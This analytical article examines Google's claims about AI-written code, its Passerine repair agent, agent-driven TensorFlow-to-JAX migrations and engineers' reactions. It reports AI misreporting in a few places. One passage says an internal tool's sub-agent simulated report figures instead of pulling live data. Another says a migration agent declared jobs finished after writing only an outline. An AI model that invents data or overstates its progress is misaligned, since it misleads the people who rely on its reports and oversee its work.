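At each step the model writes a short explanation of its reasoning and calls one tool. The software runs the tool and adds the result to a record that the model reads before the next step. Here it might search for the code that displays an event, open the file and find that the program reads the location without checking that there is one. In their tests, the researchers instructed the model to analyse the cause and write a plan before editing anything, and to update the plan as it learned more.

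The model then adds a check for a missing location and runs the tests. If one fails, the error message goes into the record, and the model can revise the fix or look for a different cause. It can also write a new test that opens an event with no location, which should fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The engineers who reviewed Passerine's fixes strongly preferred to have such a test, because it gave them more confidence in the fix, though only 39% of engineers' own fixes for crashes of this general kind in 2024 included a change to a test.

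Passerine makes several attempts at each bug in parallel. Other software discards any that don't build, that break existing tests or that show warning signs, such as ending on a failed test. A language model also lists what a proper fix should do and rejects attempts that fall short. The software groups the remaining fixes by content and picks one from the largest group, so an engineer receives at most one changelist per bug. If she approves it, the fix enters the codebase.

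| Step | With code completion | With Passerine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Engineer | Person or program that reports the bug, then a filter |
| Finding the relevant code | Engineer | Agent |
| Planning the change | Engineer | Agent |
| Writing the code | Engineer, with AI suggestions | Agent |
| Running tests and revising | Engineer | Agent |
| Approving the changelist | A second engineer | Engineer |

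With Passerine, the reviewer may be the first or even the only person to see the code. With other agents, an engineer who assigns a task herself can read the plan, correct the agent halfway through or rewrite its code before a colleague sees it.

### How often the agent is right

Cheng and colleagues tested the agent Passerine on 120 bugs that people had reported between May and September 2025. Google's engineers had already fixed the bugs and written tests, which the researchers hid from the agent. When the agent could write its fix and its own test in any order, 18% of its attempts passed the hidden tests. Of the fixes the software selected for review, 30% to 32% passed, depending on the selection method.

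Passerine probably does better in real use, because the researchers included bugs that the filter would normally drop. *Abstain and Validate* (2025), an earlier Google paper, found that skipping unpromising bugs and rejecting weak fixes could together raise the success rate by up to 39 percentage points on 174 human-reported bugs. Cheng and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google had released stronger models by April 2026.

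A fix can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) first evaluated Passerine with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, giving it 20 attempts at each bug. At least one attempt passed the tests for 20 of the 78 bugs that people had reported (25.6%). But when the researchers read the code, they found a fix equivalent to the engineers' own for only 14 (17.9%).

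The agent did much better on 100 bugs that automatic checking tools had reported. Its fixes passed the tests for 73% of them and matched the engineers' fix for 43%. Those reports often include exact instructions for reproducing the fault, while people tend to write less. In a larger sample of Google's bugs, only 18% of descriptions contained two or more terms that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in a popular set of open-source bugs. The machine-reported bugs may also have been easier to fix, but the agent's better results on them suggest that describing the task well is an important part of what people still do.

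Cheng and colleagues also examined failed attempts. Sometimes the agent pursued a mistaken explanation until it ran out of steps, sometimes it wrote a fix that passed its own test but not the engineers' test, and sometimes it treated its new test as temporary and deleted it before finishing. A reviewer has to understand the bug to catch the first two kinds of mistake, which can take a good part of the time she would have needed to fix it.

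Reviewing can become the slowest part of the work as agents produce more code. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) reports that in Google's Office of the CTO, the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. That is one team's experience, but it is to be expected when the agent takes over almost every step except approval.

### Google's internal tools and models

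Passerine starts from a bug report and works on a single problem, while Pichai's "task forces" involve several agents. Capacity (2026) reported from his Cloud Next keynote that the agents on the migration had separate planning, orchestration and execution roles. Antigravity is the tool Pichai connected most directly with this way of working.

Google launched the public version of Antigravity in November 2025, alongside its Gemini 3 model. VentureBeat described it as a move from agents that people control remotely to agents that work independently. An engineer can start a task and do something else while the agent works. According to Real Python's guide *Google Antigravity*, developers can launch and monitor several agents at once in one app, while a separate editor still offers code completions for people who want to write code themselves. The agents also produce plans, screenshots and summaries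 of their changes, so a developer can check the work without reading a log of every step.

In the post that Willison quoted in April 2026, Osmani said Google's engineers have internal versions of Antigravity and Gemini CLI, an agent that developers run from a command line, as well as custom models. They also have Cider, the in-house editor with the AI assistant that Saluzzo was urging staff to use in summer 2025. Android Authority, relaying The Information's report, called the internal coding tool Jetski. Osmani didn't mention that name, so Jetski could be a separate tool or Google's name for one of those he listed.

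Engineers mostly use Google's Gemini models, although some DeepMind staff may also use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The Information reported that Google was training some models on its private codebase for internal use and could not release them. Training on that code is useful because Google's projects share one enormous codebase and depend on tools built for it, so a model trained only on public code has to look up a lot.

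In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* (April 2026), Kurian said that every Google product used the same version of Gemini and the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Google's coding efforts seem to have been less unified. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported the day before Pichai's post that the company was trying to bring some of its coding initiatives together. In Slashdot's extract of the article, an unnamed source said that DeepMind, Cloud, Core, Labs and Android were all pushing AI coding in different ways. Kurian was talking about products, so both accounts could be accurate.

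To calculate the 75%, Google has to combine code from all its AI coding tools. An agent's edits, a completion in Cider and a fix from Passerine leave different records. If engineers moved from a tool that doesn't label its output to one that does, the measured share would rise even if AI wrote no more code than before.

### Whether the share jumped after February

Ashkenazi told investors on 4 February that agents wrote "about 50%" of Google's code, and Pichai gave the 75% figure eleven weeks later. Either the share rose 25 percentage points in that time, or Ashkenazi was repeating the autumn figure and the share had already been rising during the winter.

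A jump after February would have meant a rise of about 2.3 points a week, compared with roughly 0.6 points a week from April to October 2025. If the share instead rose steadily from Pichai's "nearly half" on 9 October to 75% on 22 April, it would have gained 0.9 points a week and been about 65% when Ashkenazi spoke.

Her wording is slightly more consistent with a repeated figure. She referred back to Pichai in February, but this is weak evidence because she had made a similar reference in October, when the figure was only 20 days old. However, in October she said the share was "now nearly half", according to Alphabet, and in February she left out the "now". At a Morgan Stanley conference on 3 March, she mentioned having shared "the percent of code that's generated by AI" on the call but did not update it (Alphabet, 2026). She also no longer attributed the code specifically to agents.

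Pichai's post is better evidence because he dated the 50% to the autumn. If Google had measured 50% in February, he could have announced a 25-point rise in less than three months. The timing of the tools also suggests growth over the winter. Gemini 3 and the public version of Antigravity came out more than two months before the February call, so they probably had some effect on the share before then, although a company of Google's size can take months to adopt a new tool.

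There is some evidence for a jump. At Google's developer conference in May, Pichai said the company had been processing half a trillion tokens a day internally in March (Entrepreneur India, *Google Doubles Down on AI at I/O 2026*, 2026). In *Alphabet investor presentation*, Pichai and Ashkenazi (2026) reported more than three trillion a day across Google's developer tools by June, and Pichai said the number was doubling every few weeks. If those two figures cover the same tools, use grew sixfold in about three months. Growth that fast could have changed the share of code considerably within eleven weeks.

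Tokens are a poor measure of finished code, however. An agent like Passerine rereads its growing record at every step, and the researchers ran 20 attempts for each bug, of which at most one could reach an engineer. Longer tasks and more parallel attempts can multiply token use without adding any code to the codebase. Most of the reported growth also came after March, so it is weak evidence of what happened in February.

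Ashkenazi also had a reason to give a higher number if she had one. She was explaining how Alphabet would find efficiencies while roughly doubling its capital spending, and 65% would have helped her case more than 50%. But she was answering a question live and may have quoted the last figure Google had published from memory.

She probably repeated the autumn figure. The real share in February was likely between 50% and 65%, and growth probably sped up in the spring as more engineers used agents. Monthly figures would settle the matter, but Google has published only occasional ones.

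### How much code people still write

When the AI share was 25%, AI produced one line for every three that came from people. At 75% it produces three lines for every one, so the ratio of AI code to human code has risen ninefold. How much code people write also depends on the total. If total new code grew by a factor *g* between October 2024 and April 2026, then:

human-written code in 2026 ÷ human-written code in 2024 = *g* × 25% ÷ 75% = *g* ÷ 3

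Total output therefore has to triple for people to write as much as before. Starting from 400 new lines in 2024, of which AI generated 100 and people wrote 300, the possibilities look like this:

| Total new code in 2026 | AI-generated | Human-written | Change in human-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lines (unchanged) | 300 | 100 | down by two-thirds |
| 800 lines (doubled) | 600 | 200 | down by a third |
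| 1,200 lines (tripled) | 900 | 300 | none |
| 1,600 lines (quadrupled) | 1,200 | 400 | up by a third |

The AI-generated share rose from 50% to 75% between autumn and April, in little more than six months. By the same calculation, total output would have had to double in that time for the amount of human-written code to stay constant.

Pichai did not say how much new code Google produces in total. In June 2025, Google estimated a 10% gain in engineering velocity, which is not a count of lines but gives a sense of scale. If total new code had grown by only 10% since October 2024, people would be writing 63% less of it. For them to be writing as much as before, the total would have had to triple. Engineers would then have to approve three times as much code, which would be difficult if review is already the bottleneck. People at Google therefore probably write less code than they did in 2024,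 but how much less is unknown.

Engineers may not be typing much less, however. If Google's figures include pasted text, as seems likely from the 2024 and 2025 numbers, "human-written" code includes everything that engineers copy from elsewhere. In March 2025, engineers typed about 120 of every 1,000 new characters and pasted far more. With an AI share of 75% and the same total, engineers could still type 120 characters and paste 130. Almost all of the decline in human-written code would then be in pasting, which engineers have less need to do when an agent edits the files directly.

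## The code migration finished six times faster

In April 2026, Pichai said that agents and engineers had finished a "particularly complex" code migration six times faster "than was possible a year ago with engineers alone". In a code migration, engineers make the same kind of change across a large codebase, for instance to replace an old library. Pichai did not name the migration or say how Google timed it. Semafor called claims of this sort "pretty impossible to fact-check".

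Two weeks later, Google published some of the missing details. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) wrote in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* that the project converted Google's machine learning models from TensorFlow to JAX. The measurements come from *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which Google engineers had published in March. It reports speed-ups of 6.4 and 8 times, but for only two models, and it measures only the time until a converted model is ready for training, well before the model is in use.

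### From TensorFlow to JAX

TensorFlow and JAX are frameworks, collections of ready-made parts for building and training machine learning models. Most new development at Google uses JAX, which is newer and works better with the company's own AI chips, but thousands of models still depend on TensorFlow. Nikolov and colleagues estimate that converting them all by hand would take hundreds of years of expert engineers' time.

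The two frameworks work differently enough that an engineer can't simply replace old names with new ones. A layer in TensorFlow, meaning one processing stage of a model, stores and updates its own internal values as it runs. In JAX, the program has to pass those values in and out explicitly. Default settings also differ, such as a small constant used in batch normalisation, a common operation. It is 0.001 in TensorFlow and 0.00001 in Flax, the JAX library that Google was moving to. If an engineer overlooks this, the model runs without an error message but calculates slightly different results.

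### Why migrations suit AI

In a migration, the old program already does what the new one should do, so an agent can read the old code as a detailed specification and compare the two programs' behaviour. An agent that fixes bugs, by contrast, often has to guess what the program should do from a short, vague report.

Migrations also tend to involve many similar edits, so engineers can correct a repeated mistake by improving the instructions once. In its guide to large migrations, Anthropic adds that agents can work on thousands of files in parallel and use each failed build or test to find what to fix next. Its main example is Bun, a set of JavaScript tools that an Anthropic engineer moved from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. The agents produced a million lines of code and used about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's list prices.

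Bun's large test suite was written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. The new version passed all of them before the engineer merged it, but 19 bugs that the old version did not have were later found.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), a test of agents on migrations of whole codebases, found a similar problem on a larger scale. In 88 attempts, agents completed the migration and passed a fixed set of behaviour tests. Other agents then compared the old and new programs and found differences in 60 of the 88. Results also varied by type of migration, with agents scoring 31.4 on replacing the tools that build a program but only 5.6 on rewriting it in another language.

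Google's JAX project had fewer advantages than many migrations. The models came with an existing program to copy, but the code had no tests that could check the result, and the edits varied a lot from one layer to the next. A large speed-up is more impressive there than it would be on thousands of near-identical edits, but it is also harder to verify.

### The pipeline, step by step

Google's most detailed account of AI-assisted migration, *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025), covers a simpler job. Google Ads gives numeric IDs to customers, campaigns and many other things, and its programs stored them as 32-bit integers. These cannot go above 2,147,483,647, so Google was going to run out of IDs and had to move to 64-bit integers. The paper describes a system that ran every night until it had dealt with every use of an ID.

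To find the code that needs changing, the system starts with Kythe, a Google tool that indexes how pieces of code refer to one another. It finds each direct use of the ID, then the code that refers to that code, and so on for up to five steps. This deliberately produces far more locations than need changing, because a missed one could cause a fault later. Simple rules then pick out the locations that definitely need a change, those that definitely don't, and those that probably do. An engineer looks at the rest.

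To generate the edits, a version of Gemini trained on Google's code receives a whole file, the line numbers that may need work and a short instruction in English. It can also change other lines. Some edits require understanding what a line is for. For example, an online shop's program might read the first bit of a 32-bit product ID by shifting the number 31 places. If the IDs become 64-bit, it has to shift 63 places, but the program compiles either way, and searching for the name of the ID would not reveal that the 31 is wrong. The system tries each file three times and picks one of the successful attempts at random.

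Each edited file goes through six checks, starting with those that need the least computing. The system confirms that the model returned an answer, that it changed more than the spacing, and that the file is still valid code with a different structure from the original. It then prompts the model to assess whether the change was necessary. Finally, it builds the program and runs the tests. If a file fails any check, the system discards the edit and leaves the file for an engineer. *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024), an earlier description of Google's tools, says the model could also try to repair a failed build or test.

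The engineer in charge of the migration checks the edited files, corrects them where necessary and groups them into changelists. For very large changes, a Google tool called Rosie can split one edit into thousands of changelists based on who owns the code.

The owners then review the changelists. In the ID project, 306 reviewers on 149 teams in 12 time zones did this. Two of the largest IDs also needed a gradual release, during which the affected teams watched for problems. The system did not speed up these releases.

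### Three kinds of agent

This pipeline handles one file at a time, which works when the edits are small and mostly independent. A large YouTube model can have hundreds of layers and thousands of lines of code in several folders. Nikolov and colleagues found that a single agent tended to lose track of a job this large, and sometimes reported it finished after writing only an outline. They divided the work among a planner, an orchestrator and coders. This division fits the planning, orchestration and execution roles that Capacity reported from Pichai's keynote.

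The planner uses Kythe to map everything the model depends on, and writes a plan that begins with the parts that don't rely on any unconverted code. Each step should add no more than a few hundred lines and has a condition for deciding when it is complete. The orchestrator groups related steps, gives them to a coder one group at a time and decides what to do if the coder fails. The coder writes the new code, builds it, tests it and fixes any errors. When it reports that the work is finished, the software automatically prompts it to check again. The coder then writes a summary of its changes for the next coder.

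The agents also work from "playbooks", which are written instructions on Google's coding style, the differences between the frameworks and the habits of particular teams. Gemini wrote the YouTube playbook under an engineer's supervision. It compared the old and new versions of two models that engineers had converted by hand, and drew general rules from them.

The researchers tested the system on six other YouTube models, converting each more than ten times. Another Gemini-based agent, which did not see the original code, scored each conversion against an engineer-written checklist of that model's features. The full system averaged about 78%, compared with about 40% for a single agent without the special instructions. Giving the single agent all the playbooks did not help, apparently because it could not handle roughly 3,000 extra lines of guidance.

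The division of labour mattered most on the two largest models, where the full system scored 65% and 59%, compared with 9% and 22% for the basic agent. Even so, more than a third of the listed features were missing or wrong in a typical conversion of a large model, and an engineer had to find and fix them. The checklist also mainly measures completeness, so a model could satisfy every item and still produce the wrong numbers.

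Google checks this more directly with software that, according to Rogers and Ranganathan, searches for the inputs on which the old and new layers differ most, to verify that the layers are mathematically equivalent. The technical paper warns that setting up such a comparison for a full production model can be as hard as the migration itself, and that the two frameworks can give slightly different numbers even when the conversion is correct. Nikolov and colleagues told the coders to write and run equivalence tests, but did not use those tests to score the results.

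### Where the sixfold figure comes from

For the timing comparison, the researchers took two YouTube models that experts had converted by hand. They compared the time this had taken with the time an expert needed to review and fix the agents' version until it was ready for training and equally good:

| Model | Main code and dependencies | By hand | With agents | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 600 and 3,000 lines | about 16 hours | about 2 hours | 8 times |
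| Model 2 | 4,000 and 20,000 lines | about 32 hours | about 5 hours | 6.4 times |

Pichai's "six times" is therefore a rounded-down version of the lower result, assuming he used this comparison. Rogers and Ranganathan connect the two directly.

The speed-up seems to be greatest for mid-sized models, although two timed models are too few to establish a pattern. For small open-source models, experts estimated the system made the work only 1.7 times faster, because there was little manual work to save and someone still had to read the AI's code. On the largest models, the agents make more mistakes for the expert to fix.

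The figures for work with agents appear to count the expert's hours but not the time the agents spent running. That is a sensible way to measure labour, but Pichai's phrase "completed six times faster" sounds like it refers to how soon the job was done. If agents run for ten hours and an expert then spends two hours on the result, a 16-hour job needs an eighth of the labour but still takes 12 hours, which is only a third faster.

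A more serious concern is that the two timed models may be the ones Google used to write the YouTube playbook. Their sizes do not match any of the six test models, and the playbook pair are the only other YouTube models the paper describes as having a finished manual version. If so, the agents had instructions based on the correct answers, and the speed-up on an unfamiliar model could well be smaller. The six-model test suggests that the playbook helps with new models, but the researchers did not time those conversions.

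The comparison favours manual conversion in other ways too. The experts who converted the two models by hand did not write tests for individual parts of the code, which the agents always do. Nikolov and colleagues also argue that reviewing a conversion takes less expertise than writing one, so Google might be able to give the work to more people.

An expert took 32 hours to convert the larger model by hand, which is also hard to reconcile with Google's public account. Rogers and Ranganathan write that "several SWE-months" (software engineer months) of work now take a few weeks. The months may refer to a group of models, or they may include the training, debugging and release that follow the conversion. The measured speed-up does not cover those later stages, which according to the paper are likely to be laborious because some models rely on quirks of the old framework.

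"Completed" is also generous, because many of the converted models were not yet in use when the paper came out. Nikolov and colleagues said that a more precise measure of the time saved would have to wait until those models were in use, and acknowledged that subtle errors could still turn up. An error that takes an engineer three days to trace would cancel most of the 27 hours that the agents saved on the larger model.

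### How Google estimated its other savings

Google has published results for several other migrations, and the savings range from less than half to almost nine-tenths:

| Migration | Time saved | Equivalent speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit to 64-bit IDs | 50% | 2 times | Estimate by the three developers who did it |
| Joda-Time to java.time | about 89% | about 9 times | Estimate for small groups of files |
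| TensorFlow to JAX, small open-source models | about 41% | 1.7 times | Experts' estimates |
| TensorFlow to JAX, two YouTube models | 84–88% | 6.4–8 times | Experts' hours with and without agents |

The 50% figure for the IDs has the most background data. Over twelve months, three developers used the system for 39 separate migrations, which took 595 changelists. AI wrote the first version of 74% of the changelists, and developers then edited about half of those. Developers wrote the other 26% themselves. AI made 69% of the edits, measured in characters. In 2024, at an earlier stage of the project, Nikolov and Taneja put AI's share of the modifications at 80% and reported the same 50% time saving.

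The reported saving is based on the developers' impressions. Ziftci and colleagues had no records of working time, and the developers had helped shape the tool through their feedback. The researchers note that AI's share of the edits is roughly in line with a saving of half. That is weak support, because the number of characters in an edit is a poor measure of the thought it required. A developer who changes 31 to 63 types two characters, but may need an hour to find out that the change is necessary.

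The developers' estimate of a twofold speed-up is much more believable than the 78-fold figure that comes from comparing calendar time. An earlier team took about two years to migrate one ID by hand, while the three developers migrated 39 in one year. But those 39 migrations ranged from 23 to 23,800 characters of edits, and the two largest accounted for half of all the edits.

The figures for Airbnb's best-known migration have a similar problem. Covey-Brandt reports in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* that the company converted nearly 3,500 test files in six weeks, after estimating that the job would take 1.5 years of engineering time by hand. The apparent 13-fold gain compares estimated labour with calendar time. If six engineers had worked on the migration full-time, they would have used 36 weeks of labour, and the gain would be closer to twofold.

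*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) covers the ID project and several others, including the switch from Joda-Time, an old library for handling dates and times. The 89% figure comes from this paper and applies only to small groups of files. It also reports that Google moved 5,359 files from version 3 to version 4 of the testing tool JUnit in three months, and that about 87% of the AI's code entered the codebase unchanged. The paper is an experience report and does not compare AI with other methods, so its numbers show that the tools were useful but not how much better they were than the alternatives.

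Conventional software is a strong alternative to language models for simple changes. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 38,156 changes that Google made so that programs written for x86 processors could also run on Arm ones. Google had moved about 30,000 software packages by the time of the paper. Rosie generated 84% of the changes without a language model, many of them by adding a single line to a configuration file. But those changes contained only 14% of the modified lines, and the remaining work was more varied.

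Christopher and colleagues tested whether AI could do some of that work by undoing 245 past changes to code, tests and build files, then asking an agent to repair the resulting failures. It succeeded on 30%. They didn't estimate the time saved. They built the agent with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than Gemini 3 Pro, which the JAX system used.

### What a sixfold gain adds to a twofold one

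A job that takes 100 hours would take 50 at twice the speed and about 17 at six times the speed. The first doubling saves 50 hours, and going from twice to six times as fast saves another 33. Further speed-ups save less and less time. At eight times the speed, the job would take 12.5 hours, only about four fewer than at six times the speed.

The ID and JAX projects involved different tasks and different ways of estimating the savings, so the difference between their results doesn't show that Google's tools improved threefold. Newer models and the division of work among agents probably helped a lot, since single agents did poorly on large models. But Google never timed the 2024 system on a YouTube model or the 2026 system on an ID.

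Pichai's choice of baseline also makes the progress look faster. In April 2025, a year before his announcement, some Google engineers were already migrating code with AI, which the company had used for the ID project since at least 2024. If the tools of early 2025 could have halved the time for the JAX conversions, the improvement over that year would be threefold rather than sixfold. They may not have been able to, since these conversions were much harder, but the comparison "with engineers alone" doesn't show how much those tools could have helped.

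### From finished code to finished migrations

Even very fast code generation may not make a whole migration much faster. Suppose a migration takes 100 hours, with 60 spent rewriting code and 40 spent reviewing it, testing it in production and releasing it. If the rewriting goes six times faster, it takes 10 hours. If the other work still takes 40 hours, the total is 50 hours and the migration is only twice as fast.

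Bloomberg, the financial information company, ran into this problem with two AI-assisted migrations in 2026. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced 2,333 pull requests. Two months or more after the system opened them, teams had merged 729, or 31%, rejected about 10%, and not decided on the rest. The project team concluded that generating the changes was easier than getting other teams to review, test and deploy them, which was the bottleneck.

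Teams merged a much larger share of the changes when the migration software could test them first. One migration replaced the build system for C++ programs. The software could build each program and run its tests before asking anyone to review the change, and teams merged 34% of the pull requests. The other migration changed how Python programs were packaged, and many faults would appear only when the owner ran the program in production. Teams merged 11% of those pull requests. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the checks, but the C++ projects were also more alike and had an engineer assigned part-time to help with reviews.

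The low merge rates are partly due to the migrations' low priority. Neither had a deadline, and the teams reviewing the changes would see little immediate benefit. Some teams also used the AI's changes without merging its pull requests. Of 51 Python projects whose owners had rejected a pull request, 34 later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of those reused most of the AI's changes.

Google is in a better position. Nearly all its code is in one codebase, so it can update all the affected code together and run the tests centrally. It can also approve low-risk changes without asking each team. In the Arm migration, 5% of code owners refused at first, but that fell to 0.6% as they came to trust the process, and in the last phase Google approved the changes centrally. A converted YouTube model is far riskier than an extra line in a configuration file, though, so its owners would presumably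 want to examine it closely before millions of people depended on it.

### The effect on Google's total output

Google hasn't said what share of its engineers' time goes to migrations, but the formula for the effect of faster coding also works here. Here *f* is that share, and *s*, the fraction of migration time saved, is five-sixths for a sixfold speed-up.

If *f* is 10%, work that used to take 100 hours now takes 91.67 hours (90 plus 1.67), a gain of about 9%. If *f* is 20%, it takes 83.33 hours, a gain of 20%.

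| Share of time spent on migrations | Gain if twice as fast | Gain if six times as fast | Gain if instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

These gains would be large for a company of Google's size. If migrations took a tenth of engineers' time, a sixfold speed-up in migrations alone could almost match the 10% rise in engineering velocity that Google estimated in June 2025. But the table's figures depend on every migration speeding up as much as the two YouTube models did, from the first search of the code to the final release. If review and release limit the overall speed-up to twofold, as in the 100-hour example, output at *f* = 10% rises by 5.3%. The increase would be smaller still if engineers spent much of their migration time on migrations that conventional tools already handle well.

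Faster migrations may also lead Google to do more of them. Bloomberg started its project to find out whether AI would make it worthwhile to do migrations that had never been urgent enough, and Anthropic makes a similar case for projects that companies have put off for years. Google could use the hours it saves on one model to convert another that it would otherwise have left in TensorFlow. It would then have a more modern codebase, but its engineers would not have more time for new products.

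More migrations could also raise the AI share. When agents convert a model with 20,000 lines of supporting code, they may add thousands of lines that do the same job as the old ones. If Google counts those lines as new code, the percentage rises even though the product works as it did before.

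## How engineers' work at Google has changed

Google says its engineers are moving from writing code to directing agents and reviewing the results, and some engineers describe their work that way. In April 2026, VentureBeat's *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back on claim of uneven AI adoption* quoted Jaana Dogan, a Google software engineer, as saying her colleagues used Antigravity "like every second of the day". Paige Bailey of Google DeepMind said teams there had agents "running 24/7".

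Other employees agree that the work has changed but doubt that it gets finished sooner. One told 404 Media (2026) that AI had relieved the bottleneck in writing code, but "everything else has become the bottleneck", including tests, builds and human review. He said he could easily have AI generate 100 separate tasks, but finishing the job still needed people and took as long as before. Many of his colleagues were concluding that Google's systems and engineering culture were "intentionally slow" for the sake of stability, and that the pressure to speed up conflicted with this.

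A second employee lost a testing project and had to join one on agents because Google was prioritizing AI work. This person felt burnt out and was applying for other jobs. If testing is now one of the slowest steps, moving people away from it could make the bottleneck worse.

### The memes of May 2026

404 Media also saw dozens of memes critical of AI on Memegen, an internal Google message board. It described several from the weeks around Google's developer conference, I/O:

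| Date | Complaint | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Authors happily "vibe code" massive changelists (let AI write them from loose instructions) while reviewers despair | more than 160 |
| 14 May | Jetski, an internal coding tool, made up the figures in a report | more than 400 |
| 19 May | I/O presents "entirely new ways to slop" | more than 100 |
| 19 May | AI writes an operating system on stage but invents data fields in everyday use | more than 50 |

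The Jetski meme showed a real kind of failure. An employee asked where the numbers in a report came from, and the tool replied that a "secondary sub-agent" had simulated them instead of taking them from live systems. An invented number in a report is more dangerous than an invented data field, which usually stops the program from building. The number causes no error message, so someone has to think to ask about it.

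One employee estimated that colleagues had posted between the high hundreds and thousands of such memes in a year, with more after product announcements and when Jetski broke down. 404 Media could not confirm the number. A Google spokesperson said the company encourages engineers to "vigorously test and critique our internal tools" and keeps improving them in response. The spokesperson said it was critical to keep humans in the loop, but did not dispute the specific complaints.

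The upvotes come from a small part of the workforce. Alphabet had 198,933 employees at the end of June, according to dev.ua's *The AI boom did not prevent Google from increasing its staff* (2026). Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Alphabet have?* (2026) estimates that 46% of the workforce is in engineering, which would be about 92,000 people. Even if every upvote on the Jetski meme came from an engineer, only about 0.4% of engineers would have upvoted it.

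The memes and their upvotes are good evidence that these problems occur and that hundreds of employees recognise them, but very weak evidence of how common the problems are. Nobody outside Google knows how many people saw the memes, and an engineer can upvote one because it's funny and still like the tool. The complaint about reviewing has the most support, since Google's Office of the CTO reported the same bottleneck. Google surveys its engineers about AI tools, so it probably has a much better idea of how many are unhappy.

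The memes are also about last spring's tools. By October, Google was tracking productivity and quality with a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido*).

### Steve Yegge's 20% and Google's 40,000

On 13 April 2026, nine days before Pichai announced the 75% figure, the programmer Steve Yegge wrote on X that Google's use of AI coding tools was ordinary. Yegge had worked at Google for about 13 years, and was passing on the view of a friend who had been a technical director there for about 20 years. In the post, which Willison reproduces, Yegge said Google had the same split as the tractor company John Deere and most of the industry: 20% of engineers were power users of agents, 20% refused to use AI, and 60% still used chat tools or simpler coding assistants.

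Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, replied for Google that more than 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agentic coding every week. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false and just pure clickbait" and suggested that Yegge's friend "do some actual work".

The two sets of figures conflict less than the argument suggests. If Google has 50,000 software engineers, Osmani's 40,000 are 80% of them, the same share as everyone except Yegge's refusers. If it has 90,000, they are 44%. Osmani's figure includes both engineers who give an agent one small task a week and those who run several agents all day, while Yegge's 20% covers only the second kind. Yegge's 60% is harder to reconcile with Osmani's figure, because if Osmani is right, many of those engineers must have been using agents at least occasionally.

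Yegge replied that the important question was whether agents had replaced older ways of working. According to VentureBeat, he suggested token use as a better measure and offered to retract his criticism if Google could show that its engineers met that standard. Dogan rejected tokens as a measure of productivity, comparing their use to judging a great writer by word count. A week after the first post, Yegge said that Google employees from several parts of the company had contacted him anonymously and broadly agreed with him. Because these employees chose to contact him, their messages are weak evidence about the average engineer.

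Pichai's 75% does not settle the dispute either, because it is an average over code, not over people. A small group of heavy users can produce most of the code. For example, with Yegge's split and 100 engineers:

| Group | Engineers | New lines each | Total lines | AI-generated lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power users of agents | 20 | 1,200 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Users of simpler tools | 60 | 200 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
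| Refusers | 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 40,000 | 30,000 |

In this invented example, the AI share is 75% even though four out of five engineers are not power users. The power users would each have to submit six times as much code as other engineers. That may be more than most people can review properly, but it is possible for engineers who run several agents in parallel. Google could resolve the question by publishing how AI-generated code is distributed among its engineers.

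### Pressure to use AI

Google has been pushing its employees to use AI since at least July 2025, when Pichai told staff at a meeting that they needed to use it daily for the company to move forward. Managers then asked people to show how they were using it, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*, which cites Business Insider. By February 2026, managers had extended the expectation to sales, strategy and other non-technical teams, and had told some employees that AI use would count in their performance reviews, according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*, which also cites Business Insider.

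This pressure could raise the AI share without saving any time. An engineer who expects her manager to ask about AI has a reason to give an agent a job she could have done just as quickly herself. But a former employee told Bloomberg that engineers often ran into capacity limits on the tools because of competition for computing power, according to Slashdot's extract.

It could also distort estimates of how much time AI saves. The employee who described the new bottlenecks told 404 Media about pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning claims about how long a project would have taken without AI. Pichai (2026) made a claim that depends on such an estimate in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, saying that a Chrome team was on track to finish two years of work in three months, eight times faster, by using AI to restructure code. The three months were a forecast, and the two years seem to have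 been a plan. The comparison may be fair, but it is weaker evidence than the JAX migration, where experts had converted two models by hand.

### Claude Code at DeepMind

Google wants most of its engineers to use its own tools. Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, emailed them to say they should write code only with the company's AI, according to The American Bazaar. Google bans rival products such as Anthropic's Claude Code because of security concerns, but employees can request an exception if they have a business case, according to Slashdot's extract.

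Three former employees told Bloomberg that DeepMind teams working on the Gemini model, internal applications and open-source models used Claude Code. One of them argued that top engineers should have the best tool available, even if a competitor makes it. Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* described tension between "the Claude haves and have-nots", because the company was pressing everyone to use AI but allowing only some to use Claude.

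Osmani said during the Yegge dispute that employees could use Anthropic's models on Vertex, Google's cloud service for AI models. His statement and the reports of a ban could both be true, since Google may let employees use Claude through its own cloud for some purposes but not let them use Claude Code on its private codebase.

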